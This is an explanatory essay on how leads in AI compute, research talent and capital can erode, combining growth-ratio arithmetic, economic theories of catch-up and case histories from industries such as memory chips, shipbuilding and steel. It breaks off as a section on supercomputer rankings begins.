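# How leads in AI compute, talent and capital erode

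## What counts as a lead, and the arithmetic of losing one

A lead in artificial intelligence can mean having better models than anyone else, or having more of the inputs used to make them, mainly computing power ("compute"), research talent and capital. American technology companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies own far less. A lead like this over the same rival can grow by one common measure and shrink by another in the same year.

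### Compute, talent and capital

Compute comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, which run by the thousand in data centres. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, needs compute to run experiments, train models and serve customers (engineers call this last use inference). Compute is also its largest expense. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, chips and the time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the only three leading companies whose accounts allowed a breakdown: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

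Researchers decide which experiments to run on the chips and find methods that get more out of each chip. Capital pays for both the researchers and the chips. The largest laboratories now plan data centres costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far above their current profits and, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), perhaps more than they can raise by themselves.

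### Gap, share, ratio and lag

Suppose the leader has 72 units of compute, the follower 10 and everyone else 18. These are roughly the proportions that Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives for the United States, China and the rest of the world since 2022. The absolute gap is 62 units, the leader's share is 72%, and the lead ratio (the leader's quantity divided by the follower's) is 7.2. The time lag is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, and calculating it requires knowing how fast the leader has been growing.

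Suppose that over the next year the leader triples its stock to 216 units and the follower quadruples its own to 40. The ratio drops from 7.2 to 5.4, while the gap grows from 62 to 176. An official could correctly report either that the leading country is pulling away, based on the gap, or that its lead is eroding, based on the ratio.

A share also depends on third parties. If leader and follower both triple while everyone else grows fivefold, the leader's share falls to 64%, although its ratio to the follower is still 7.2. The lag depends on the pace of growth as well as on the ratio. A ratio of 7.2 means a lag of about 1.8 years if both rivals triple every year, and about 2.8 years if both double every year.

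The ratio is the most useful of these measures for predicting who will overtake whom, because how it changes depends only on the two growth rates. The lag is better for judging what a follower can do today, since the follower can attempt roughly what the leader had the hardware for 1.8 years ago.

### The unit

The number of chips is a poor measure of a compute lead, because chips differ so much in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

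Converting to H100-equivalents can also lower a chip count. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the 2025 output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at about 800,000 chips, equivalent to only about 530,000 H100s (range 450,000 to 620,000). Part of that range comes from uncertainty about the chips' performance. Huawei's newer 910C has no published 8-bit rating, so the estimate assumes one about twice the 16-bit rating.

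These nominal ratings leave out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, which matter a great deal when a model works through a long task by itself. Jason Li of Epoch AI built an index that includes both, and found that the world's capacity for such "agentic" work grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. So a lead ratio in H100-equivalents may not hold in other units if one rival's chips are short of memory.

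### Owning, hosting and using

Compute has an owner, a site and a user, and these can be three parties in two countries.

Google owns more AI compute than any other company. At the end of 2025 it had about a quarter of the world total, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and its frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with advertising and recommendation systems. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and owned almost none of them. It rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Although Google owns far more compute, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI may use slightly more than DeepMind, whose figure could be anywhere from 1 million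 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

A company can also gain the use of chips without owning or moving them. Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for its own models. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user, a change that a record of owners alone would not show.

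Comparisons between countries have the same problem with location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can use many of them remotely. This matters most for China. US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips abroad, generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, subject to sanctions screening and some restrictions on use. A count of chips in China therefore misses part of the compute that Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips also exclude this rented compute.

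Chips also spend time in transit and waiting to be installed. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

### The formulas

Let R be the lead ratio today, and let G_L and G_F be the factors by which leader and follower multiply their quantities each year (3 for tripling). Then:

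- R after t years = R × (G_L / G_F)^t
- time lag = ln R / ln G_L
- catch-up time = ln R / ln G_F
- time to parity = ln R / ln(G_F / G_L)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a fraction such as ln R / ln G is the number of yearly multiplications by G needed to reach a factor of R. The time lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, so it uses the leader's past growth. Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped growing. Time to parity is how long it would take if both kept growing, and it exists only if the follower grows faster.

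If R = 7.2 and the leader has been tripling its stock each year, the initial lag is about 1.8 years. How the lag changes after that depends on the two growth factors.

| Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Ratio after one year | Catch-up time | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 7.2 | 1.8 years | never |
| 3× | 4× | 5.4 | 1.4 years | 6.9 years |
| 2× | 3× | 4.8 | 1.8 years | 4.9 years |

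The row in which the follower quadruples shows how much the choice of measure matters. The same lead has a catch-up time of about seventeen months and a time to parity of nearly seven years. The absolute gap keeps widening for about six of those years and then closes in under ten months, so anyone who waited for it to shrink before declaring that the lead was eroding would have very little notice.

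Time to parity is also far more sensitive to the growth rates than to the ratio. If the true ratio were 50% larger, at 10.8 instead of 7.2, parity would take 8.3 years instead of 6.9. But if the follower's growth factor were 3.5 instead of 4, parity would take 12.8 years, and with a factor of 5 it would take 3.9. Growth rates over a year or two are what analysts know least well. In an early extrapolation, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, with a crossing by mid-2026, but noted in the same analysis that Anthropic's growth since July 2025 had been nearer 7-fold. Using 7-fold instead of 10-fold makes the time to parity about 50% longer, whatever the starting ratio.

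For the same two companies, a flow (what a party adds or spends over a period) and a stock (everything in use at a moment) can give different starting ratios. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's compute spending as growing 4-fold a year against OpenAI's 3-fold, the same rates as in the middle row of the table. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, a ratio of about 2.4, and at those growth rates parity is three years off. But an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, against OpenAI's own 1.9. That ratio is only 1.4, which puts parity about a year off. Epoch AI suggests that one possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's spending rose steeply towards the end of the year, which would show up fully in its year-end capacity but only partly in its bill for the whole year.

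These dates show when the follower would reach parity if present growth rates continued, and they are not forecasts. If the leader's stock tripled every year, it would have grown almost 1,900-fold by the time the follower reached parity in 6.9 years. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of world output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that its rapid growth will continue beyond that year.

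The formulas also assume that the follower's growth is independent of the leader. This is a tolerable approximation for chips but not for model capability, because followers learn from leaders. Economists call knowledge that reaches rivals without full payment a spillover. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how spillovers affect catch-up time. In the simplest case, the follower advances at a steady speed through its own research and also closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month by picking up what the leader has already worked out. If the leader halts, the follower has less to pick up as the gap shrinks, so the last stretch depends on its own slow research. Catch-up then takes ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u is the ratio of progress picked up from the leader to progress from the follower's own research at the time of the halt.

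Gan considers a follower that is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a halted leader. Those two figures imply a u of about 3.9, meaning that roughly 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The figures are from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and nobody has measured them, but whatever the true values, the more of a follower's progress comes from the leader, the more its catch-up time exceeds its lag. If both sides pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, the gap in capability stays fixed, but the catch-up time in Gan's fuller model falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and to 5.7 after two.

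### Why shares of a fast-growing stock are unstable

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, two thirds of the stock at the end of a year is new, so a party's past purchases count for little.

If the leader starts the year with 72 of 100 units and buyers add 200 more, the total grows to 300. If the leader wins only half of these additions, it ends the year with 172 units, or 57% of the total. Its share has fallen by fifteen percentage points, even though it retired no chips and its own stock grew 2.4-fold. Had the total grown by 10% instead, winning half of the additions would have reduced the leader's share from 72% to 70%.

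In general, the gap between a party's share of the stock and its share of the additions is divided each year by the stock's growth factor. In the example, the gap starts at 22 points (72 less 50), falls to about 7 after one year, and is under 2.5 after two. Its half-life, the time it takes to shrink by half, is less than eight months when the stock triples yearly and about seven years when the stock grows by 10% a year.

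Growth has slowed somewhat from the pace in this example. The compute that vendors sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If the stock grew 2.5-fold, the leader in the example would end the year at 59% instead of 57%, so the conclusion still holds. A leader's share can also rise. If it won 85% of the additions in a year when the stock tripled, its share would go from 72% to 81%. A leader's share of additions is therefore an early sign of whether its share of the stock will rise or fall.

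A share of compute can only rise so far. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world's, because they already hold most of it.

### Ageing chips

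The arithmetic so far doesn't account for chips aging. Chips age in several ways, and estimates of their useful life differ partly because people have different kinds of aging in mind.

AI chips age fast at the frontier. Epoch AI found that, for Nvidia's chips from the V100 onwards, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A chip can still do other work after that, but how long it pays to keep it running is disputed. Cloud companies used to assume a life of about six years, AFP (2025) reported. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues for one to three. The investor Michael Burry expects large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate along with a rebuttal from the research firm Alpine Macro.

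The best argument that chips have a short useful life is that newer ones do more computation with the same electricity. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much per watt as the A100 of 2020. If a data centre cannot get more power, every old chip uses electricity that a new one would put to better use, and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* concludes that at some point the old chip is not worth running, regardless of its value in the accounts. But the blogger Sean Goedecke cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server. These are companies' claims about their own equipment, though they are consistent with a market in which buyers cannot get enough chips of any age.

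The dispute over how long chips last has little effect on the measurement of leads, at least for now. In a stock that triples every year, chips more than three years old make up one twenty-seventh of the total, under 4%, so scrapping them all would barely reduce it. For this reason Epoch AI does not subtract retirements from its totals. If growth slowed to 30% a year, chips of that age would eventually make up 46% of the stock, and every estimate of who is ahead would depend heavily on how long chips last. Retirement also removes a larger share of the stock from whichever rival is growing more slowly. After some years of annual doubling, a leader has an eighth of its stock in chips over three years old, while a follower whose stock triples each year has less than 4%.

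### Researchers

A lead in talent erodes differently from a lead in compute. Nobody can triple the number of experienced AI researchers in a year, so new entrants do not quickly outnumber the existing stock as new chips do, and shares of talent would change slowly if people stayed where they were. But researchers can resign, whereas a company keeps the chips it owns until it sells or scraps them.

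If the leader has 72 researchers and the follower has 10, and five move from the leader to the follower, the ratio falls from 7.2 to 4.5. Most of that drop comes from the follower's gain, because the ratio would have fallen to 4.8 if the follower had trained five new researchers itself. But researchers who move also bring what they know, and their former colleagues still know it, so the follower gains knowledge that the leader keeps.

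Retention, the standard measure for talent, is the share of researchers who are still in a country or company after a stated time. Small differences in annual retention compound. An employer that keeps 90% of its researchers each year has 59% of the original group after five years, while one that keeps 80% has 33%. A lead in talent therefore has to be constantly replenished even when no rival is growing, unlike a lead in chips over the same few years.

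Research talent also has no standard unit like the H100, which can be used to measure compute. A head count gives a new graduate the same weight as the inventor of a method that everyone uses, but employers don't value them equally. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to leading researchers, offered them enormous pay packages and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". Whether those researchers accepted would barely change a head count.

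## Economic theory: when followers catch up and when leaders pull away

The formulas for catch-up and parity take each rival's growth rate as given. Economists have tried to explain those rates, mostly for countries and manufacturing firms, and have found sound reasons for followers to grow either faster or slower than leaders. Which reasons apply depends on the technology and on what the follower can obtain.

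### The advantages of coming late

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron popularised the idea that a late start can help. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that backward countries, once they began to industrialise, often grew at a different speed from the advanced countries and did not simply retrace their path. They could borrow methods the leader had to invent, and they found substitutes for the capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs they lacked. England could rely on the market, as Fishlow (2003) explains in *Alexander Gerschenkron*. Germany, which started later, built large banks to finance industry. In Russia, which was further behind still, the state took on much of this role.

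In Gerschenkron's theory, the further behind a country starts, the more abruptly it will grow, the larger its plants will be, and the harder its government will squeeze consumption to pay for investment. Fishlow objects that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the interests competing for control of the state and gave no central place to the many countries that failed to develop. Because the theory is drawn from successes, it can explain how followers caught up but is a poor guide to the next one's chances.

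*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) made the argument more exact by comparing the age of the technology in each country's machines. When the leader replaces a ten-year-old machine, it gains ten years of technical progress. A follower's ten-year-old machine may contain technology that was already twenty years old when the follower bought it, so replacing it with a current one gains thirty years of progress. If best practice improves by 2% a year, the leader's new machine is 22% more productive than its old one, and the follower's is 81% more productive. The follower can make that leap only once, so Abramovitz expected catching up to slow as the gap closed.

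Abramovitz also thought that most followers were behind because they lacked the means to use the leader's methods. To use them, a country needs educated workers, and firms and banks that can organise and finance large enterprises. He called this "social capability", and held that a country's potential for rapid growth is greatest when it is technologically backward but socially advanced. He admitted that nobody knew how to measure it. This is a weakness, because after a country fails to catch up, anyone can say that it must have lacked the capability.

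The part of the argument about old machinery barely applies to AI compute, because stocks grow so fast that neither leaders nor followers have much obsolete equipment to replace. A follower in AI would have to gain mainly by borrowing methods.

### Borrowing can stabilise a gap without closing it

A simple equation shows how far borrowing can take a follower. As in Gan's simplest case, the follower advances both through its own work, here at a rate λ, and by borrowing, which adds σ times its proportional distance from the leader. But this time the leader does not halt, and its technology keeps improving at a rate g. If R is the lead ratio in technology, then:

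follower's growth rate = λ + σ(R − 1)

Suppose the leader's technology grows at g = 3% a year, the follower's own work adds λ = 1%, and the follower absorbs the leader's technology at a rate of σ = 2%. A follower with a quarter of the leader's technology (R = 4) grows at 7%, so the gap narrows. If R is only 1.5, the follower grows at 2% and the gap widens. In both cases the ratio settles at 1 + (g − λ)/σ = 2, where leader and follower both grow at 3%. Tripling σ to 6% lowers the lasting ratio to 1.33, but the follower closes the gap completely only if its own work advances as fast as the leader's.

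Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson reach a similar result in *Technology and Economic Development* (2026), using a fuller model in which individual firms decide whether to adopt new technology. Every country ends up growing as fast as the world's technological frontier, but each stays a different distance behind it. Weak schooling, poor management, scarce credit and frontier methods that do not suit local conditions all increase that distance. So even when the lead ratio is steady, rivals may be copying the leader heavily just to keep their relative position.

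The equation also implies, implausibly, that a follower can always recover by falling further behind. Copying takes skill, and a follower can fall too far behind to have it. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) models a developing economy that combines foreign technology with its own people's skills. Depending on its policies and starting point, the economy can keep pace with the frontier or stagnate at a minimal level of technology that no longer depends on the frontier. Cohen and Levinthal, quoted by Howitt and Mayer in their work on cross-country incomes, warned that failing to invest early in a field may rule out acquiring the capability later.

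### How production leaves the leader

To explain where firms make things, Raymond Vernon (1966), in *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle*, assumed that firms in all advanced countries had equal access to science, but that a firm was quicker to notice what nearby customers wanted. American customers had the highest incomes and American employers paid the highest wages, so American firms were likely to be first with products for the well-off and with machines that saved labour.

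American firms also made those products at home at first, despite high wages. While a design is still changing, a producer needs to talk constantly to customers and suppliers, and has few competitors forcing it to cut costs. Once the design settles, long production runs become possible and costs matter more. Demand grows in other rich countries, and an American firm will tend to build a factory there when making and shipping an extra unit from home costs more than producing it locally. Vernon thought fear of losing a market prompted such investments more reliably than hope of profit. When a product is fully standardised and sells mainly on price, production may move to poorer countries.

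Vernon's evidence included moves within the United States. Makers of standard electronic parts such as resistors moved to the low-wage South, while custom-built and research-oriented production stayed near its markets. The product cycle thus explains how a leader can lose the manufacture of one product after another and still lead, as long as it keeps introducing new ones. In *The Product Cycle Hypothesis in a New International Environment* (1979), Vernon wrote that the hypothesis had lost some of its force because innovating companies now had subsidiaries in many countries and national markets had changed.

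### Why a lead can sustain itself

In many industries, producers become more productive as they gain experience, which economists call learning by doing. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) presents a model in which this keeps the leader ahead. Two countries, called Britain and America, have equal workforces and can make food or manufactured goods. Britain starts with much higher productivity in manufacturing, so it makes all the manufactured goods and gains all the experience. Its productivity keeps rising, though more and more slowly, while America's potential productivity in manufacturing stays the same.

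This works only if experience stays in the country that gained it. Brezis and colleagues defend the assumption by citing Alfred Marshall, who observed in 1890 that when an industry gathers in one place, its secrets are "as it were in the air". Skilled people hear about each other's improvements and add to them. These knowledge spillovers between firms strengthen the leading region as long as the knowledge stays there. Workers also move towards clusters. Abramovitz points out that immigration helped the receiving countries produce on a larger scale, and that leaders could do lasting harm to the economies behind them. British factory-made cotton ruined the Irish linen industry, and Ireland's young men left for jobs in Britain and America.

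Large-scale production can favour the leader for decades. Over more than a century, the other fifteen countries in Abramovitz's data made no net gain on the United States on average, although their own productivity levels moved closer together. He suggested that one reason was that the most promising technologies before the Second World War rewarded large scale and used a lot of capital and raw materials. America had a big market with fairly uniform tastes, plentiful resources and rapidly growing capital. Other countries could study American methods but could not use them as profitably.

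If a leader and a follower both reinvest everything they earn, the ratio of the leader's capital to the follower's grows only if the leader earns a higher return, for instance because its size lowers its costs. At returns of 15% for the leader and 10% for the follower, a ratio of 7.2 rises to 7.5 in a year. A follower that can raise money from outside investors doesn't have to rely on its profits. In Gerschenkron's account, German banks provided this kind of funding. Abramovitz notes that new investment tends to flow from rich, slow-growing countries to poorer, faster-growing ones, though the returns later flow back.

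### How experience can become a handicap

Brezis and colleagues built their model to explain why leaders sometimes lose their position despite all this. In their model, a new technology may at first be less productive than the old one is for workers experienced with it. This makes the new technology unattractive to the leader, whose workers earn high wages, but attractive to a follower whose workers earn less.

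An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose workers in the leading country earn $20 an hour and produce 10 units an hour with the old technology, so each unit costs $2. Workers in the following country earn $10 an hour and could produce only 4 units, at $2.50 each, so the follower does not compete. A new technology then arrives that initially lets workers in either country produce 6 units an hour. A unit made with it would cost $3.33 in the leading country, so firms there ignore it. In the following country it would cost $1.67, which undercuts the leader's $2.

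The follower's firms adopt the new technology, and competition for workers raises the wage there to $12. At that wage, a unit costs $2 to produce in both countries. The follower then learns quickly because its technology is new, while the leader has little left to learn about the old one.

| Stage | Leader's output per hour | Follower's output per hour | Leader's wage ÷ follower's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
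| Before the new technology | 10 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Follower adopts it | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Productivity is equal | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |
| New technology matures | 11 | 24 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the two countries have changed places, and the old leader no longer manufactures. The model gives the wage ratio of 2 in the first row if consumers spend two-thirds of their income on manufactures.

In the model, even a far-sighted firm in the leading country would not accept temporary losses to learn the new technology, because whatever one firm learns, all firms in the country learn. Each would rather keep using the old technology and switch later, so nobody switches. A well-informed government could improve on this by paying firms to adopt early.

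The handover requires a fairly narrow set of circumstances. If workers new to the technology could produce only 4.5 units an hour, a unit would cost the follower $2.22 and neither country would adopt the technology. At 11 units an hour the leader would adopt it immediately, as it would if its experience with the old technology carried over and raised its starting productivity to that level. With these wages, initial productivity has to be between 5 and 10 units an hour. If the leader's wages were only 25% higher than the follower's, the range would shrink to between 8 and 10. A technology that never got beyond 9 units an hour would narrow the gap without producing a new leader. The model doesn't show how long the handover takes, since that depends on how fast people learn.

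Wages also matter less in AI, where chips and the time to run them are the largest expense. For the argument to apply, success would have to drive up some other cost in the leading country. Brezis and colleagues mention high rents and congestion for regions and cities, and the cost of power for data centres might be an equivalent. *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities* (Brezis and Krugman, 1993) uses the same mechanism to explain why upstart cities overtake established ones when a new technology makes local experience irrelevant.

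Abramovitz considered another handicap, which arises because the parts of an old industrial system fit together. Replacing one part may mean rebuilding others that belong to someone else. This handicap does not depend on wages, and he left open how much it had contributed to Britain's decline.

### Who has more reason to invest

John Vickers's 1986 article "The Evolution of Market Structure When There Is a Sequence of Innovations" models two firms competing for a series of cost-saving inventions, each of which goes to the firm with more to gain from it. The outcome is "increasing dominance" if the leader keeps winning, and "action-reaction" if the laggard wins and the firms take turns in front. Vickers found that intense competition between the firms favours increasing dominance, while milder competition favours action-reaction.

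Suppose the leader makes a product for $10 a unit and the laggard for $12, and customers buy 30 units minus one for each dollar of the price. An invention would let its owner make the product for $9. If customers all go to the cheapest supplier, a leader with the invention can charge just under $12, sell 18 units and make $54. If the laggard gets the invention instead, it has to charge just under $10, so it sells 20 units and makes $20, while the leader makes nothing. The invention is worth $54 to the leader and $20 to the laggard, so the leader outbids the laggard.

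If each firm instead decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells, the laggard keeps some customers whatever happens. With the same costs and demand, the invention is worth about $24 to the leader and $29 to the laggard, so the laggard wins. A shortage of capacity makes a market more like this one, because the cheapest supplier cannot serve everybody. So while compute is scarce, developers that are behind may have more reason to keep investing than they would in an all-out price war.

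In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) modelled two firms that each choose how hard to work, with the outcome depending partly on luck. They identified several competing effects and found that the gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits. In the example, combined profits under price competition are $54 if the leader gets the invention and $20 if the laggard does, so the gap would tend to widen. In the milder case they are $89 and $94, so it would tend to narrow.

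A leader may also hesitate to innovate because a new product would replace one it already profits from. Brezis and colleagues summarise two results on this "replacement effect". Gilbert and Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist will still innovate ahead of its challengers if the outcome of research is certain. Reinganum showed the following year that if the outcome is uncertain, the monopolist may put less effort into research than its challengers and rely on its existing profits while they last.

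The economist Philippe Aghion, Vickers and other co-authors then developed models of "step-by-step" innovation, in which a laggard must match the leader's technology before it can pass it. When firms are level, competition spurs each to innovate to escape it. Fiercer competition can discourage a laggard, because catching up only lets it compete with the leader on level terms. In the simplest version, no firm can get more than one step ahead. If each level firm innovates at a yearly rate n and a laggard catches up at a yearly rate c, including by imitation, then one firm is ahead for a fraction 2n/(2n + c) of the time.

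With n = 0.3 and c = 0.6, a lead lasts 20 months on average and some firm is ahead half the time. If imitation becomes harder and c falls to 0.2, a lead lasts five years on average and some firm is ahead three-quarters of the time. Akcigit and Ates (2021), cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, similarly linked growing concentration among firms to slower diffusion of knowledge from the best firms to the rest. However, a wide gap gives laggards more to copy. In Jovanovic and MacDonald's models, inequality in technology prompts imitation, which reduces the inequality. Each firm in these models tends to rely mainly on either innovation or imitation.

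### Conditions that favour one side or the other

Knowledge spillovers help followers catch up when they reach rivals, but they favour the leader when they stay within its cluster. If knowledge spreads easily, a follower with far less compute should produce models that trail the leader's by a short, fairly steady interval, and its progress should slow when the leader's does. If knowledge stays within the cluster, the interval should lengthen as the leader gains experience, though it might then shorten when experienced people move to the follower.

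Leaders should do well during long periods of small improvements, since these build on what they already know. A major change in technology threatens them only if their experience is of little use afterwards and the new method at first looks worse than the old one. In that case, the leader would keep improving the old method while a less established rival got better results each year from the new one. A leader that is among the first to adopt the new method will probably keep its lead through the change.

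If economies of scale are strong, the leader's cost per unit of computing should keep falling relative to the follower's, and its share of new capacity should exceed its share of existing capacity. If size brings no such advantage, growth depends on who can raise money, and outside investors can finance a follower as easily as a leader.

None of this helps a follower that cannot obtain an essential input. Even with good researchers, ample capital and full knowledge of the leader's methods, a follower denied advanced chips by export controls can add compute only as fast as smuggling, rental abroad and domestic production allow. Signs of this constraint would be unusually high prices for restricted chips, heavy state spending on substitutes, and research aimed at getting more out of less hardware. The lead ratio for talent or capital would also fall while the ratio for compute stayed the same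 or rose.

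## Case histories of industries and technologies where the leader changed or held on

Economic theory allows a lead to last or collapse, but gives little idea of how often each happens or how long it takes. Industrial history offers some evidence on both. The first case is memory chips, where the lead changed hands twice in little more than a decade and then stayed put.

### Memory chips

American companies dominated the early market for DRAM, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) traces how they lost it. Japanese electronics companies spent much of the 1970s a generation behind. Each time they had nearly mastered one chip, American companies brought out the next, with four times the memory. The Japanese caught up by developing the 16K chip and its successor, the 64K chip, together.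 They finished the 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans.

Japan then won the DRAM market mainly through better mass production. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese manufacturers. It found six times as many errors in chips from the best American company as in chips from the worst Japanese one. The Japanese chips were also cheaper. Most American manufacturers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM.

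From 1973 to 1978, Japanese chipmakers spent 17.8% of their sales on capital investment, against 12% for American ones, and by 1983 the Japanese were spending more in total. Most American chipmakers sold little besides chips, so they cut investment when chip sales fell. AT&T and IBM had other income, but antitrust rules barred them from selling chips on the open market. The Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics groups, which could support them through a slump. The Japanese government helped with easy credit, tariffs and a joint research programme called the VLSI Project. Historians still disagree about how much the project mattered, since only 15% to 20% of its budget went to joint laboratories.

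South Korea repeated the process. Korean companies made their first commercial DRAM in 1984. Samsung became the largest DRAM producer in 1992 and the largest producer of all memory chips in 1993, nine years after that start. Korea as a country took fifteen years, passing Japan in 1999. It still imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment in 1989, so it took the lead without being able to make the machines it depended on. A follower can do this only if equipment suppliers are willing and allowed to sell to it.

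Trade policy unintentionally helped Korean DRAM producers. In 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on a minimum price for DRAM in the American market, to limit price competition between their producers. Japanese companies made windfall profits, but Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, point out that the agreement also let Korean producers consolidate their position. Lee and Malerba give the Korean government less credit, because it doubted the industry's prospects and did little to help Samsung enter.

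### Ships and solar panels

The lead in shipbuilding has changed three times. British yards built more than half of the world's tonnage before the First World War. Japan passed Britain in 1956, South Korea passed Japan around 2000, and China passed South Korea around 2010. Each newcomer started with lower wages and built large modern yards, usually with cheap credit or subsidies from the state. Britain's lead survived two world wars and eroded over about four decades, whereas South Korea's lasted only about ten years.

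Leadership changed faster in solar panels. Japanese and German companies were among the largest producers in the early 2000s, but China had passed them by the end of the decade and now makes more than 80% of the world's panels. European governments had created much of the demand by subsidising buyers, while Chinese banks and local governments helped finance the factories. That speed may not be normal, even for clean technology. Binz (2020) compared four clean-technology industries and found that the speed of early leadership changes differed significantly between them.

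### Windows and traps

Lee and Malerba call a succession of such reversals a catch-up cycle. They argue that a follower overtakes the leader when a change in technology, demand or public policy opens a "window of opportunity" for it and the leader responds badly. They drew on detailed studies of six industries, in which these windows differed greatly.

Motorola, which invented the mobile phone, lost its lead in the shift from analogue to digital technology. It kept investing heavily in analogue models because it believed customers would follow it, while the European Union backed a single digital standard. Nokia passed Motorola in 1998. Samsung passed Nokia in 2012, after Nokia had hesitated over smartphones and stuck with its own operating system.

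Japan took the lead in steel from the United States in about 1980, partly because its companies adopted the basic oxygen furnace, an Austrian invention, while American companies stuck with older methods. The Japanese government had negotiated a collective licence that cut the royalties. The Korean company POSCO overtook Nippon Steel in output in 1998, according to *Rise of latecomers and catch-up cycles in the world steel industry* (Lee and Ki, 2017). POSCO had equipped its second mill cheaply during a slump, when the owners of the best technology were less reluctant to sell it.

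American labour contracts helped shape the market for regional jets. Agreements between US airlines and pilots' unions effectively kept aircraft with more than 50 seats off regional routes, which helped the Canadian company Bombardier, a maker of 50-seat jets, overtake the Dutch company Fokker in 1995. Airlines later won looser terms and wanted larger aircraft, and Brazil's Embraer passed Bombardier in 2005. Fokker and Bombardier could both have lost their leads without being complacent.

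Complacency is hard to identify in advance. Lee and Malerba describe an "incumbent trap", in which the leader sticks with an old technology for too long. But they admit that ignoring a new technology can be a sensible decision at the time, as in the model by Brezis and colleagues. American chipmakers faced this choice in the late 1970s, when the industry was about to move from three-inch to five-inch wafers (the discs of silicon from which chips are cut). Larger wafers could lower costs but were harder to use without spoiling the chips. Japanese companies, which had less to lose, took the risk sooner.

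In a 1999 comparison of industries, the economists David Mowery and Richard Nelson put more weight on institutions. Lee and Malerba credit them with many examples of universities, banks and governments in leading countries that were slow to respond to change. For instance, a country's schools may keep training people for the old technology, and its banks may keep financing it. Mowery and Nelson also criticised Vernon's product cycle for following a single product through one life cycle, when many industries go through several technologies.

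They defined leadership to include being ahead in technology, production or marketing as well as in sales, which makes some reversals hard to date. In the 2000s, Toshiba developed new generations of NAND flash memory sooner than Samsung, but Samsung was quicker to mass-produce them and became the market leader. Shin doubts that anyone can say whether the technological lead also passed to Samsung.

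Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017), in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership*, simulated how industry leaders are displaced. Leadership tended to change when a new technology was highly disruptive and the leader was slow to adopt it. Followers gained some market share and then stalled if the technology was less disruptive, and leaders kept their lead if they were less committed to the old technology. The simulation shows that this explanation is coherent but can't confirm it, because the economists designed the model to resemble the histories of memory chips and mobile phones.

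### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. The ranking is based on HPL, a test of how quickly a machine solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Owners submit their own results, so the list covers only machines they choose to report.

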